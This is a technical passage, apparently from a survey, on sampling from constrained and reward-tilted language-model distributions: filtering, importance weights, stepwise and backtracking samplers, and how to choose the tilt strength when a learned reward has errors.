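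Other networks can also serve as proposals, as long as the program can sample from them and compute their probabilities. The token-deleting sampler is one, though *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) notes that samplers built on top of it depend heavily on the quality of the proposal. Another proposal can be built from a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model fitted to imitate the base model. Its limited set of states allows dynamic programming over the ways a text might end, and one such model can serve many keyword rules without retraining. Kim and colleagues doubt that this approach would extend easily to rules that aren't about particular words.

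Researchers who estimate how often a model produces rare outputs also have to choose a proposal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a proposal model to measure the chance of a harmful answer to a given query, and describes this choice as critical to how many samples the estimate needs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes two more ways to make a proposal. One repeatedly raises the probability of the draws that came closest to the rare event, and the other perturbs the base model's parameters directly.

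### One divergence bounds both error and cost

For a yes-or-no constraint, the simplest use of a proposal is to draw from q until a text obeys the rule, and return it. With A again the share of q's texts that pass, and q′ the distribution of those that do, filtering raises the probability of every valid text by the same factor, so q′(x) = q(x)/A. All of the target's texts are valid, which means that for each of them

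log p(x)/q(x) = log p(x)/q′(x) − log A.

Averaging over the target gives the identity of Kim and colleagues used earlier:

KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q′) − log A.

They also read it as a Pythagorean theorem, because q′ is the valid distribution closest to q. The mean number of draws is 1/A, so plain filtering exactly reaches the lower limit above, and no other procedure that draws from q the same number of times on average can have a smaller KL(p‖r).

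Neither term on the right can be negative, so KL(p‖q) is an upper bound on each. If KL(p‖q) is 1 nat, filtering accepts at least 37% of draws and its output is at most 1 nat from the target. The two terms add up to 1 nat, so they can't both reach that limit. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't limit the distance from the target, since a proposal whose draws always pass can be arbitrarily far from it.

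Suppose a rule allows only responses C and D on the four-response menu. The target gives them probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and filtering the base model takes five draws per output on average. Now suppose a prompt changes the proposal's probabilities for A to D to 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Filtering then accepts 80% of draws, so each output takes 1.25 draws on average, but it returns C and D equally often. The error is 0.131 nats and the acceptance term, −log 0.8, is 0.223, for a total of 0.354. Filtering the base model has zero error, but its acceptance term, −log 0.2, brings the total to 1.609 nats.

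### Fitting a proposal to a rare word

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, fits a proposal q by minimising KL(p‖q), starting from valid texts elicited by a prompt, and then filters draws from q. For 30-token texts containing "amazing", the acceptance rate rose from 0.0023 to 0.416, so each output takes 2.4 draws on average instead of 435. The filtered output was 0.633 nats from the target. Adding −log 0.416 = 0.877 to this gives a KL(p‖q) of about 1.5 nats, down from 6.07.

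The sampler that forces the word into the last position is far worse, at 6.06 nats. All of Kim and colleagues' fitted proposals, including those trained only on the base model's filtered texts, stayed below 3 nats after filtering. With the same budget of 800,000 training draws, the prompt-started proposal beat every proposal trained only on those filtered texts on both error and acceptance.

For the story-ending task, Kim and colleagues used GPT-2 fine-tuned on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence everyday stories, and gave it five very negative openings, such as one about an uncle who falls ill and can't afford health care. A story counts as valid if a classifier's score for joy in its last sentence is above 0.98. The base model produces a valid story 0.5% of the time and the fitted proposal 30.6%, which cuts the mean number of draws per valid story from 200 to 3.3.

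Filtering here ensures only that a story meets a classifier's threshold. One accepted story about a badly behaved boy named Mike ends with "This gift has made a huge difference to my son." The sentence is joyful, but the story contains no gift. A better proposal or more draws would not fix this, because the target distribution includes such endings.

### What prompting does to the texts

Prompting alone also raised the acceptance rate in both tasks, a good deal with Gemma-2B and less with the smaller GPT-2, but it led to a much larger divergence from the target. The table shows how similar the outputs are to one another, using two measures. Self-BLEU, used earlier, measures shared word sequences, and semantic similarity compares pairs of outputs by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Lower figures mean more varied texts.

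| Task | Measure | Target | Fitted, then filtered | Prompted, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" | Self-BLEU, two-word sequences | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| "Amazing" | Self-BLEU, five-word sequences | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 |
| "Amazing" | Semantic similarity | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Stories | Self-BLEU, two-word sequences | 0.744 | 0.753 | 0.827 |
| Stories | Self-BLEU, five-word sequences | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.554 |
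| Stories | Semantic similarity | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

The fitted proposal's texts are about as varied as the target's, while the prompted ones are clearly less varied. The fitted proposal also avoids the position bias described earlier, with "amazing" appearing fairly evenly throughout its texts. One prompted output begins with "3 most amazing facts about marine animals", while a fitted one mentions Staten Island's "dog-friendly beaches and amazing shops" in passing. Kim and colleagues found the same position bias with the words "restaurant" and "world".

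Filtering can't correct the proportions among texts that contain the word. It removes the texts without the word and multiplies the probability of each remaining text by the same constant, so if a prompt makes early mentions ten times too common relative to late ones, they are still ten times too common after filtering. Correcting the proportions requires importance weights.

### Five prompts and a fitted model for "Wikileaks"

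Eikema and colleagues used QRS to test prompted proposals with weights. The target was texts containing "Wikileaks" from GPT-2 small, which produces one in about 7,000 draws. Of the five prompts, one was just the word, another repeated it three times, and two were lead-ins, "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:" and "Here are the latest developments on Wikileaks:". The fifth left out the name but mentioned that Julian Assange had founded the medium in 2006. Their fitted proposal was a copy of GPT-2 that Khalifa and colleagues had trained towards this target.

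The prompts differed noticeably in quality. At a TVD of 0.3 from the target, some had about ten times the acceptance rate of plain filtering of the base model, without any training. The fitted proposal did much better, reaching a TVD of 0.1 at about a hundred times the base model's acceptance rate. The next table gives its figures for "Wikileaks" and "amazing", again with GPT-2 small.

| Word | Method | Mean draws per output | TVD from target | KL from target, nats |
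|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wikileaks" | Filtering the base model | about 7,000 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wikileaks" | Fitted proposal with QRS | 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Wikileaks" | Fitted proposal with QRS | 120 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| "Wikileaks" | Fitted proposal with QRS | 1,200 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| "Amazing" | Filtering the base model | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| "Amazing" | Fitted proposal with QRS | 13 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "Amazing" | Fitted proposal with QRS | 130 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
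| "Amazing" | Fitted proposal with QRS | 830 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The setting in the last row is worse than filtering the base model, which gives exact samples in half as many draws. For the rarer word, even the most accurate setting takes only about a sixth as many draws as filtering. The smallest divergences in the table are uncertain by a third or more of their value, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

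A fitted proposal also helps estimate Z. A million draws from GPT-2 contain about 150 texts with "Wikileaks", which gives an estimate of 0.00015 with a relative standard error of about 8%. A million draws from the fitted proposal give 0.00014 with an estimated error of 1%. The two estimates agree within that uncertainty, a check that requires two proposals and so can't come from a single pilot.

### Paraphrases by way of German

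The proposal doesn't have to be derived from the base model. In their paraphrase experiment, Eikema and colleagues wanted fluent English sentences with the same meaning as a given question. Their target was GPT-2's distribution restricted to sentences whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the question's embedding. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.) GPT-2 would hardly ever produce such a sentence unprompted, so they generated candidates with the round trip through German described earlier and computed each candidate's probability under both the German-to-English translator and GPT-2.

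The experiment used three questions: one about an insurance company, one about Doctor Who references in a song, and one about the French for "cool". At an acceptance rate of one in 100,000, the estimated TVD was nearly zero for the insurance and "cool" questions and above 0.4 for the Doctor Who question. The 2021 workshop paper reported 0.20 for one of the two values that the later account puts near zero. These estimates also have the blind spot described earlier. The experiment needs 100,000 translations per output, so it is a demonstration rather than a practical paraphraser.

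Most of the sampled paraphrases had the right meaning, but some had mistakes in capitalization or question marks, and one misspelled the insurance company's name. When the measured TVD is close to zero, such errors suggest a problem with the target distribution, which can be fixed by changing its formula, for instance with a stricter similarity test. When the TVD is 0.4, the sampler could be the cause. Eikema and colleagues see this separation of modelling from sampling as an advantage of the approach.

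### Correcting the filtered texts with weights

The error remaining after filtering is KL(p‖q′). Importance weights can reduce it, but this requires more draws and a pass through the base model for every valid candidate. Invalid candidates have weight zero, so they don't need a pass.

In the menu example with the prompted proposal, C has weight 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 and D has weight 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. The table shows the effect of different caps.

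| Method | Mean draws | Share of C | Share of D | TVD from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the base model | 5 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Filter the prompted proposal | 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| QRS, cap 0.2 | 1.54 | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0.135 |
| Exact rejection, cap 0.375 | 1.88 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |

The cap of 0.2 equals Z, a setting that Kim and colleagues found to be a reasonable compromise in their own tests. With this cap, the program accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), so the chance of drawing and accepting x is the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Summing over all texts gives an acceptance rate of 1 − TVD(p, q), here 0.65. With a proposal at a TVD of 0.9 from the target, the program would still accept a tenth of its draws.

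Filtering without correction is enough for someone who needs one acceptable sentence. But the texts need to appear in the right proportions if they will be used to estimate averages, or as training data in place of the base model's valid texts. Filtered texts from a fitted proposal may already be close enough, but those from a prompted proposal probably aren't.

To find out, the user needs some texts from the target. For a yes-or-no constraint,

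KL(p‖q′) = (mean of log a(x)/q(x) over texts from the target) − log(Z/A),

and any base-model draw that passes the check is an exact target text. Kim and colleagues drew about a million texts from each base model for this purpose, which left 2,300 valid ones for "amazing" and 5,000 for the stories. Because these come from the base model, they include the kinds of text that the proposal neglects, which a pilot from the proposal could miss.

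KL(p‖q) is a better measure of a proposal than its acceptance rate if the user intends to correct the error fully. Bringing the error near zero takes at least exp(KL(p‖q)) draws on average. That minimum is about 4.5 draws for the fitted "amazing" proposal, although its uneven weights will raise the actual number. The minimum is 428 for the sampler that forces the word at the end, compared with 435 for filtering the base model.

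Correcting the forced sampler exactly takes the full 435 draws. The sampler follows the base model until it has to force the word, so its weights never exceed 1. The weights equal 1 for texts that contain the word without forcing, and their mean is Z, so exact rejection accepts at rate Z, as filtering the base model does. The same holds for token deletion whenever some valid text can be generated without a deletion. Such samplers always satisfy the rule, but they don't reduce the number of draws needed for exact samples.

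In the earlier experiment of Kim and colleagues, the filtered output was about 2 nats from the target, and QRS halved the binned divergence with 1.36 times as many draws as filtering. By the lower limit, that many draws can reduce the full divergence by at most log 1.36 = 0.31 nats, so at least 1.69 of the 2 nats remained. Halving the full divergence would take at least 2.7 times as many draws as filtering, and removing it would take at least 7.4 times as many.

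## Lowering the cost by rejecting unfinished texts

The methods described so far evaluate a text only when it is complete. If an unfinished text already shows that the result will score badly, a program can save compute by discarding the text's last few tokens and redrawing them. To do this without distorting the output, the program needs a measure of how promising each unfinished text is.

The right measure is F(u) from the first section, the average factor over all the base model's completions of a partial text u. We call u a prefix and F(u) its value.

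### Exact samples one step at a time

Suppose a program has reached the prefix u. It draws the next token v from a(v | u) and accepts it with probability F(uv)/β_u, where the local cap β_u is at least F(uv) for every possible v. After a rejection, it draws again from the same prefix. The accepted tokens then have the distribution

a(v | u) · F(uv)/F(u) = p(v | u).

The intermediate values cancel when we multiply these probabilities along a finished text, leaving a(x)·F(x)/F(empty text). F(x) is the finished text's own factor and F(empty text) is Z, so the product is P(x)/Z = p(x).

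In the earlier film-review example, "Honestly" has a value of 0.2, because only a fifth of the reviews that open with it avoid the banned word "bad", and "Overall" has a value of 1. With a cap of 1, the program accepts a draw of "Honestly" a fifth of the time and always accepts "Overall", so "Honestly" opens one in six of the outputs, which is the correct share.

### The saving comes from the local caps

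The mean number of draws at a prefix u is β_u/F(u). For a reward tilt, suppose the program uses the same cap β at every step. The target passes through u with probability a(u)·F(u)/Z, so averaging β/F(u) over prefixes gives a mean of β/Z draws per step. Ordinary rejection draws β/Z whole texts on average. If all texts have the same length, both methods therefore generate the same number of tokens on average.

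Fitting a cap to each prefix can greatly reduce the number of draws. The mean number of draws at a prefix is then the largest value of p(v | u)/a(v | u). Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that this ratio can be at most 2 at every step while the ratio for whole texts reaches 2^H, where H is the number of steps. The coin text, at 1.4 draws per flip, was an example of this reduction.

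A step can also be a block of several tokens, such as a sentence. Rejecting blocks of ten flips takes 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 29 draws per block, or about 2,900 flips in total, compared with 140 when rejecting one flip at a time. With single tokens, a program can sometimes avoid rejection by computing the value of every candidate. There are too many possible sentences to do this, so block-level methods have to draw candidates and then reject or resample them.

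F is still hard to obtain, since F of the empty text is Z. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a program that can score only finished texts can't avoid an exponential number of reward evaluations. In their construction, the base model writes random binary strings and the reward favours a hidden random subset of them. If p(x)/a(x) can be as large as C, the program needs more than C/40 reward evaluations to guarantee a TVD of at most 1/4. Practical methods therefore rely on checks or estimates that give some information about F.

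### Checking a few tokens instead of the whole vocabulary

For many hard constraints, a program can tell when a token makes a valid ending impossible. Testing every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 is slow, though, if the test is an arbitrary piece of code. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, test only the tokens that the program draws. At each step, the method does the following:

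1. It draws a token from the base model's next-token probabilities and tests it. If the token fails, the method removes it from the vocabulary for this step and draws again.
2. It keeps the first token that passes as the next token of the text, and records ψ, the total probability of the tokens removed so far.
3. It continues drawing from the remaining tokens, including the one it kept, until a token passes again.
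4. It returns the estimate α̂ = (1 − ψ)/(n + 1), where n is the number of failures in both rounds.

The kept token has exactly the same distribution as under token deletion. On average, α̂ equals α, the total probability of the permitted tokens. Suppose an "Honestly" review has reached the point where "bad" has probability 0.8. Then α̂ is 0.1 if the first draw is "bad", 0.5 if only the second round draws "bad", and 1 if neither does. These cases have probabilities 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04, so the mean of α̂ is 0.2, the true α.

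The product of the α̂'s along a text is an unbiased estimate of the importance weight that corrects for token deletion. The correction happens only if the sampler uses these weights, for instance to resample among several finished texts. Particle methods such as sequential Monte Carlo use them earlier. They extend several partial texts together, repeatedly copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

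The mean number of failures in the first round is the sum of a(v | u)/(a(v | u) + α) over the forbidden tokens v. A forbidden token adds much to this sum only if it is at least about as probable as all the permitted tokens together. If one forbidden token has probability 0.999 and α is 0.001, the method rejects about one token on average, whereas rejection without removal would reject 999. In tests on pattern matching with Llama 3.1 8B, the method typically checked two or three tokens per step. It generated a string in 0.13 seconds, compared with 6.91 seconds when the program tested the whole vocabulary.

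Lipkin and colleagues also measured task scores in five domains. The score for molecules measures drug-likeness, and each of the others is the share of outputs that were correct.

| Task | Base model | Token rejection, no weights | Ten whole texts, filtered | Token rejection with weights, five partial texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.903 |
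| Planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.990 |

The weights made no real difference for molecules and patterns, where the check rejects a token exactly when no valid ending remains. They helped in the other three domains, where the check can miss dead ends. The scores used in these comparisons don't measure distance from the target distribution. The weights also slow generation, with JSON documents taking 10.5 seconds each instead of 3.8.

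### Learned caps for reward tilts

With a graded reward, no token is strictly forbidden, so the program needs a numerical estimate F̂(u) of each prefix's value. Developers usually get this estimate by training a network to predict the final factor from partial texts. Exact rejection with these estimates also needs a cap, and the only cap known in advance is often the worst case for the whole reward scale, which wastes draws as described above.

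Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, learn a cap that depends on the prefix. Its logarithm is b(u) + τ, where b(u) is a prediction of the next step's log value and τ is a safety margin. They choose τ by the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for rare large values:

τ = [log(1/δ) + log(mean of exp(κ·(log F̂(uv) − b(u))))]/κ.

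The mean is over prefixes the sampler reaches and next steps the base model proposes. This choice keeps the probability that a proposal exceeds its cap at or below δ, which the user sets. Training chooses b and the constant κ to minimise a bound on the sampling error. The method always accepts a step above its cap, so it amounts to QRS at every step.

Madhow and colleagues tested the method on diffusion models, which refine a whole output over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. Their theory also covers autoregressive models with a length limit. In one test, LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, wrote three sentences beginning with A, B and C. Unguided generation had a mean reward of 0.766. At λ = 10, exact stepwise rejection raised this to 0.923 with 12.6 times as many model calls, the learned caps raised it to 0.917 with 1.59 times as many, and best-of-2 raised it to 0.893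 with twice as many.

Those runs used δ = 0.5. The method's error bound adds at least 2δ per step, so the bound guarantees nothing at this setting. The evidence of accuracy is that the method's rewards resemble those of exact stepwise rejection, but this comparison doesn't measure errors in F̂, which both samplers share.

Some decoders add limits that move the output further from p. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes a decoder that keeps a reasoning step if its learned score reaches a threshold. After a set number of failed attempts, the decoder keeps the highest-scoring one, and after a set number of rejections in one answer, it stops rejecting. This may produce better answers, but the decoder doesn't sample from the tilted target because it doesn't accept steps in proportion to their value.

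### How errors in the value estimate compound

Small errors in F̂ add up when every step depends on it. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a base model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability and a rule that forbids c, so every valid text should be equally likely. Suppose F̂ is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever a prefix ends in a. The stepwise sampler then writes a with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524 instead of 0.5. The TVD from the target is about 0.06 for 10 letters, 0.19 for 100 and 0.55 for 1,000.

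Longer blocks reduce the number of errors but need more draws. With blocks of ten letters, the faulty estimate affects only the last letter of each block, so the TVD at 100 letters falls to 0.06. But most ten-letter blocks contain a c, so the program has to generate about 6,000 letters instead of about 160. *ETS* (2026) bounds the TVD for a sampler that chooses among M candidates at each step. Its bound also grows with the number of steps, through the estimation error and an error of order 1/M from having finitely many candidates.

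In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the estimate is correct but one token late. F̂ is then the same for every candidate token, so the sampler reproduces the base model. The late estimate shows whether the previous token was a bad choice, but a sampler that only moves forward can't go back and replace that token.

Errors don't build up in this way if each estimate F̂(u) equals the average of F̂(uv) over the base model's next steps v. The estimates are then the exact values for some other target, and stepwise sampling draws from that target. If each estimate is within a factor κ of the true value, the TVD is at most √(2·log κ) for any length, whereas the general bound is H times as large.

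### Detecting the error

The same consistency condition provides a test of F̂. Set F̂ to 1 for the empty text and to the true factor for finished texts, and let F̄(u) be the average of F̂(uv) over the next steps v. The importance weight of a finished text from the stepwise sampler is then the product of F̄(u)/F̂(u) over its steps. If F̂ is exact, every weight equals Z. Otherwise the weights vary more as errors accumulate. In the three-letter example, the effective sample size is about 80% of the number of samples for texts of 100 letters and 10% for texts of 1,000. Token deletion is the special case in which F̂ is 1 for every permitted prefix, and F̄ is then α.

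*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* also uses these weights to correct the output. At each step, the program draws M candidates, averages their estimated values to get F̄, and picks one with probability proportional to its estimated value. It then uses the finished text as an IMH proposal. The acceptance test remains exact even though F̄ comes from a sample, because the program uses the same candidates to choose the step and to compute the weight. As with any weights, a sample that misses the most underproduced texts will understate the error.

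The estimates can also reveal a mistake before the text is finished. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer to write balanced brackets and recorded F̂ as it completed a difficult opening. In completions that became impossible to balance at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 positions, the average F̂ fell rapidly soon afterwards. These are averages over many texts, so a drop in a single text is weaker evidence of a mistake.

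### How accurate the estimate has to be

The one-step error ε of a value estimate is the largest relative gap, in either direction, between F̂(u) and F̄(u). *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* proves that the uncorrected stepwise sampler's TVD after T steps is at most 2Tε. This bound is useful only when ε is well below 1/(2T).

The paper's lower bound on the steps any sampler needs grows as (1+ε)^(2T/3). At T = 300, it falls from about 190 million steps at ε = 0.1 to about 2 at ε = 1/300. With an error of order 1/T, the bound therefore no longer grows exponentially, and the paper proves that a particle method needs only polynomially many partial texts. The constants are large, though. If values change by at most a factor of 2 per step, the number of partial texts proved sufficient for a TVD of 0.1 at T = 300 is about 38 million. Using whole sentences as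 steps makes T much smaller, but the guarantee still mainly describes how the required computation grows.

The amount of computation depends on the total error across all steps. If the values of finished texts are exact and every one-step error is at most 1/T, no estimate is wrong by more than a factor of (1 + 1/T)^T, which is less than e. A one-step error of 0.1 over 300 steps allows a total error of 1.1³⁰⁰, or about 10¹². An estimate that stays within a constant factor of the true value at every prefix can also avoid exponential computation if the sampler can undo its earlier choices.

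### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, lets the sampler delete tokens as well as add them. It moves from a prefix u to each extension uv with probability proportional to a(v | u)·F̂(uv), or deletes the last token with probability proportional to F̂(u). It stays at u half of the time, as the convergence proof requires.

In the long run, the walk moves from u to uv as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to a(uv)·F̂(uv). From a finished text x the only move is back, so the walk visits x in proportion to a(x)·F̂(x). If F̂ is the true factor for finished texts, this is proportional to P(x), and errors in the estimates for unfinished texts affect only how long the walk takes. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, about H²·(1+ε)⁴ steps are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished text, so the program may have to repeat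 it about H times, though a modified walk brings the total back to about H² steps.

The table shows results for the bracket task, with 3,000 completions per method. The base model rarely completes the chosen opening correctly. The methods had only a learned F̂, even for finished texts. Block resampling draws several continuations and picks one with probability proportional to F̂, while block best-of-N picks the one with the highest F̂.

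| Method | Mean steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Stepwise sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block resampling, 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| Block best-of-N, 8 blocks of 1 token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Backtracking | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |

Of these methods, only backtracking combined high accuracy with variety. In a second test, with true factors for finished texts, its bracket positions were closer to the target's than stepwise sampling's were on all 12 openings. It also took fewer steps than filtering the base model on 10 of the 12, but only by a factor of at most 2.3, and filtering is exact. The completions were only 17 tokens long, and backtracking's advantage over filtering should grow with length.

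To save time, the program in the experiments stopped at the first finished text it reached instead of letting the walk settle, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the output. The theorem's guarantee that errors in F̂ affect only the running time therefore doesn't apply to these results.

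## Choosing the tilt strength when the reward is a learned model

All the samplers described so far aim at a fixed target distribution. When the reward is a learned model, that distribution includes the model's mistakes, and a more accurate sampler reproduces them more faithfully. Users therefore have to choose λ, or the number of candidates N, by measuring the true quality that the learned reward approximates, such as human judgement or passing tests.

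Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives response D on the four-response menu a reward of 3 when its true value is 0, while the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C are correct. The table gives the exact averages under the tilted target.

| λ | Mean learned reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.69 | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.96 | 1.72 | 0.89 |
| 1.39 | 2.14 | 0.82 |
| 2.08 | 2.58 | 0.57 |
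| 3.00 | 2.84 | 0.27 |

As the tilt strength λ increases, the learned reward keeps rising, but true quality peaks at λ ≈ 0.96 and is below the base model's by λ = 2.08. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as this pattern, in which true quality falls beyond some tilt strength while the learned reward and the KL divergence from the base model keep growing.

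Let t(x) be the true quality of a text. Differentiating its mean under the target with respect to λ gives the covariance of t and r under that target:

slope = mean of t·r − (mean of t)·(mean of r).

Raising λ therefore improves quality as long as texts with higher learned reward also tend to be better, among those the target currently favours. Quality starts to fall when the covariance between learned reward and quality drops below zero. If that covariance is already negative at λ = 0, even a slight tilt lowers quality.

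The point at which stronger selection starts to lower true quality depends on the sampler. On the same menu, best-of-N's true quality peaks at 1.19 when N = 6 and falls below the base model's at N = 24. Best-of-6 and the tilt at λ = 0.96 return the flawed D about equally often (26% and 28%), but best-of-6 returns the worthless A only 2% of the time, compared with 16% for the tilt.

### When quality must rise and then fall

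Khalaf and colleagues replace each learned reward with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, among the base model's answers. Let Q(u) be the mean true quality of answers at percentile u. The mean quality of best-of-N is the average of Q under the density N·u^(N−1) derived earlier. In their toy example, Q is proportional to u¹²·(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, so quality peaks near the 92nd percentile. Mean quality rises from 0.19 at N = 1 to 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, then drops to 0.32 at N = 80.

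Their main theorem is too strong. It states that, for any bounded true reward, mean quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as N grows. Suppose quality is 0 in the bottom fifth of learned-reward percentiles, 1 from there to the 90th, 0 up to the 99.9th and 2 above that. Best-of-N then has mean quality 0.70 at N = 1, 0.77 at N = 2, 0.10 at N = 30 and 1.26 at N = 1,000, so it turns twice. The proof applies a sign-counting theorem for fixed functions to a function that changes with N.

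*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the correct version, that the best-of-N curve has no more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, adding candidates never lowers quality. If Q rises and then falls all the way to the top percentile, quality peaks once, at a finite N that may be 1. The same sign-counting argument applies to λ, because the factor exp(λ·r) has the property it requires.

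Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues analyse a learned reward equal to a bounded true reward plus independent noise. Quality keeps improving with N if the noise is Gaussian, but levels off if it is Laplace, which has fatter tails. With still heavier tails, an extreme score is most likely due to a large error, so the mean quality of best-of-N eventually returns to the base model's. Mean quality can fall below the base model's even with Gaussian noise if the errors vary most for bad answers.

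A flaw confined to the top fraction δ of answers has little effect until N is around 1/δ. Gui and colleagues looked for such flaws in 65 pairings of a task and a reward model, with 32 stored answers per prompt. The top four answers were worse than the prompt's average in six pairings, all on the same code-writing task. With one reward model, correctness peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, correctness fell as soon as N exceeded 1, and the losses reached 7.6 to 17.1 points. Hacking was uncommon at these budgets, but pools of 32 can't show what happens at N = 1,000.

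### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues also found a way to sample almost exactly from the percentile-tilted target a(x)·exp(λ·u(x)) without a cap or an acceptance test. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number n from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n + 1 candidates, and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

The winner is below percentile u if the one guaranteed candidate is (probability u) and all the extra ones are (probability exp(−μ(1 − u))). Differentiating the product gives the density

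(1 + μu)·exp(−μ(1 − u)).

The tilt's density is proportional to exp(λu), so its shape differs from best-of-Poisson's mainly by the slowly varying factor 1 + μu. When λ is set so that both have the same mean percentile, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats. Because the means are equal, this difference is exactly the KL divergence from best-of-Poisson to the tilt, so the TVD between them is at most 0.06. At μ = 3, which means four candidates on average, the matching λ is about 4.1 and the difference is about 0.0007 nats. At μ = 10 the matching λ is about 11.1, so for strong tilts λ is close to the mean number of candidates.

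Best-of-Poisson does not approximate a tilt on the raw reward. In the earlier example where one text in 10,000 has reward 10, the raw tilt at λ = 1 gives those texts 69% of the probability, while best-of-Poisson with an average of ten candidates returns them at most 0.1% of the time. The lower rate is a safeguard if the extreme rewards are errors, but a loss if they are real. The number of candidates also varies between requests, and at μ = 3 one request in 20 gets only one candidate.

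### Finding the turning point

HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, needs one sample of answers with both learned scores and true scores t. It converts the learned scores to percentiles u and searches numerically for the setting where the slope of mean true quality is zero. For best-of-N, this is where the mean of t·(1/N + log u) over the outputs is zero. For soft best-of-N, it is where the covariance of t and u within each candidate pool, averaged over pools, is zero. (The paper's main text gives the covariance over all outputs, but its appendix derives the within-pool version, which is correct.) A zero slope can also mark a minimum or a lower peak, so it is safer to plot the whole curve.

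The researchers tested these methods in two settings. In the first, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the researchers reversed the learned reward's ranking of the top-scoring summaries. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

The second setting used 12,600 stored answers to each of 800 prompts. An established reward model supplied the "true" scores, and much smaller models, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preference labels, supplied the learned ones. Reward hacking was worse with less training data and when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Soft best-of-N with a tuned λ reached the same peak as best-of-N and then stayed nearly flat as N grew. Optimizing some learned rewards lowered the "true" score from the start, so the best setting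 was λ = 0. In other runs, the "true" score fell or stayed flat and then rose at large N. Since the "true" reward is itself a learned model, the experiment measures agreement between two models, not quality as people would judge it.

### How reward errors grow with the tilt

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward over the base model's texts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean absolute error over texts from the target is at most

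ε·√C, where C = E[w²]/Z².

C is the number of draws divided by the effective sample size (ESS), so a falling ESS also indicates how much larger the reward's errors may be on the texts the tilt favours. On the menu, ε is 0.67. At λ = log 2, C is 1.66, so the bound is 0.86, and the actual error is 0.57.

Aminian and colleagues bound how far soft best-of-N falls short of the best possible answer. Their bound has three parts:

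- an error term, which grows with λ from the reward's mean squared error towards its largest squared error
- a term for having finitely many candidates, which shrinks as N grows
- a term proportional to 1/λ, for tilting too weakly

The bound therefore favours an intermediate λ when the reward has errors. It is too loose to use for choosing λ, since on the menu at λ = 0.96 it is above 17, although no response is worth more than 2. They also show that soft best-of-N can have a smaller bound than best-of-N, but a smaller bound does not prove that the answers are better. In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model answered adversarial prompts, and a language model judged the results. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and soft selection made the drop smaller.

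### When best-of-N is optimal, and a pessimistic alternative

Best-of-N can raise a text's probability at most N-fold, so C is at most N and the error term is at most √N·ε. Huang and colleagues choose N to balance this error bound, which grows with N, against the shortfall from the comparator, which shrinks. If the comparator's probability for any text is at most a fixed multiple of the base model's, a well-chosen N comes close to the smallest shortfall any method can guarantee. This condition holds for pass-or-fail tasks where the comparator is the base model conditioned on answering correctly.

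If only the comparator's C is limited, best-of-N can do worse than the best possible method for any choice of N. With rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall is of order (C·ε²)^(1/3), while the smallest achievable shortfall is of order (C·ε²)^(1/2). For C = 4 and ε = 0.05, these are 0.22 and 0.10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses the χ² penalty described earlier, which directly limits C. Its target is

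a(x)·max(0, r(x) − ν)/κ,

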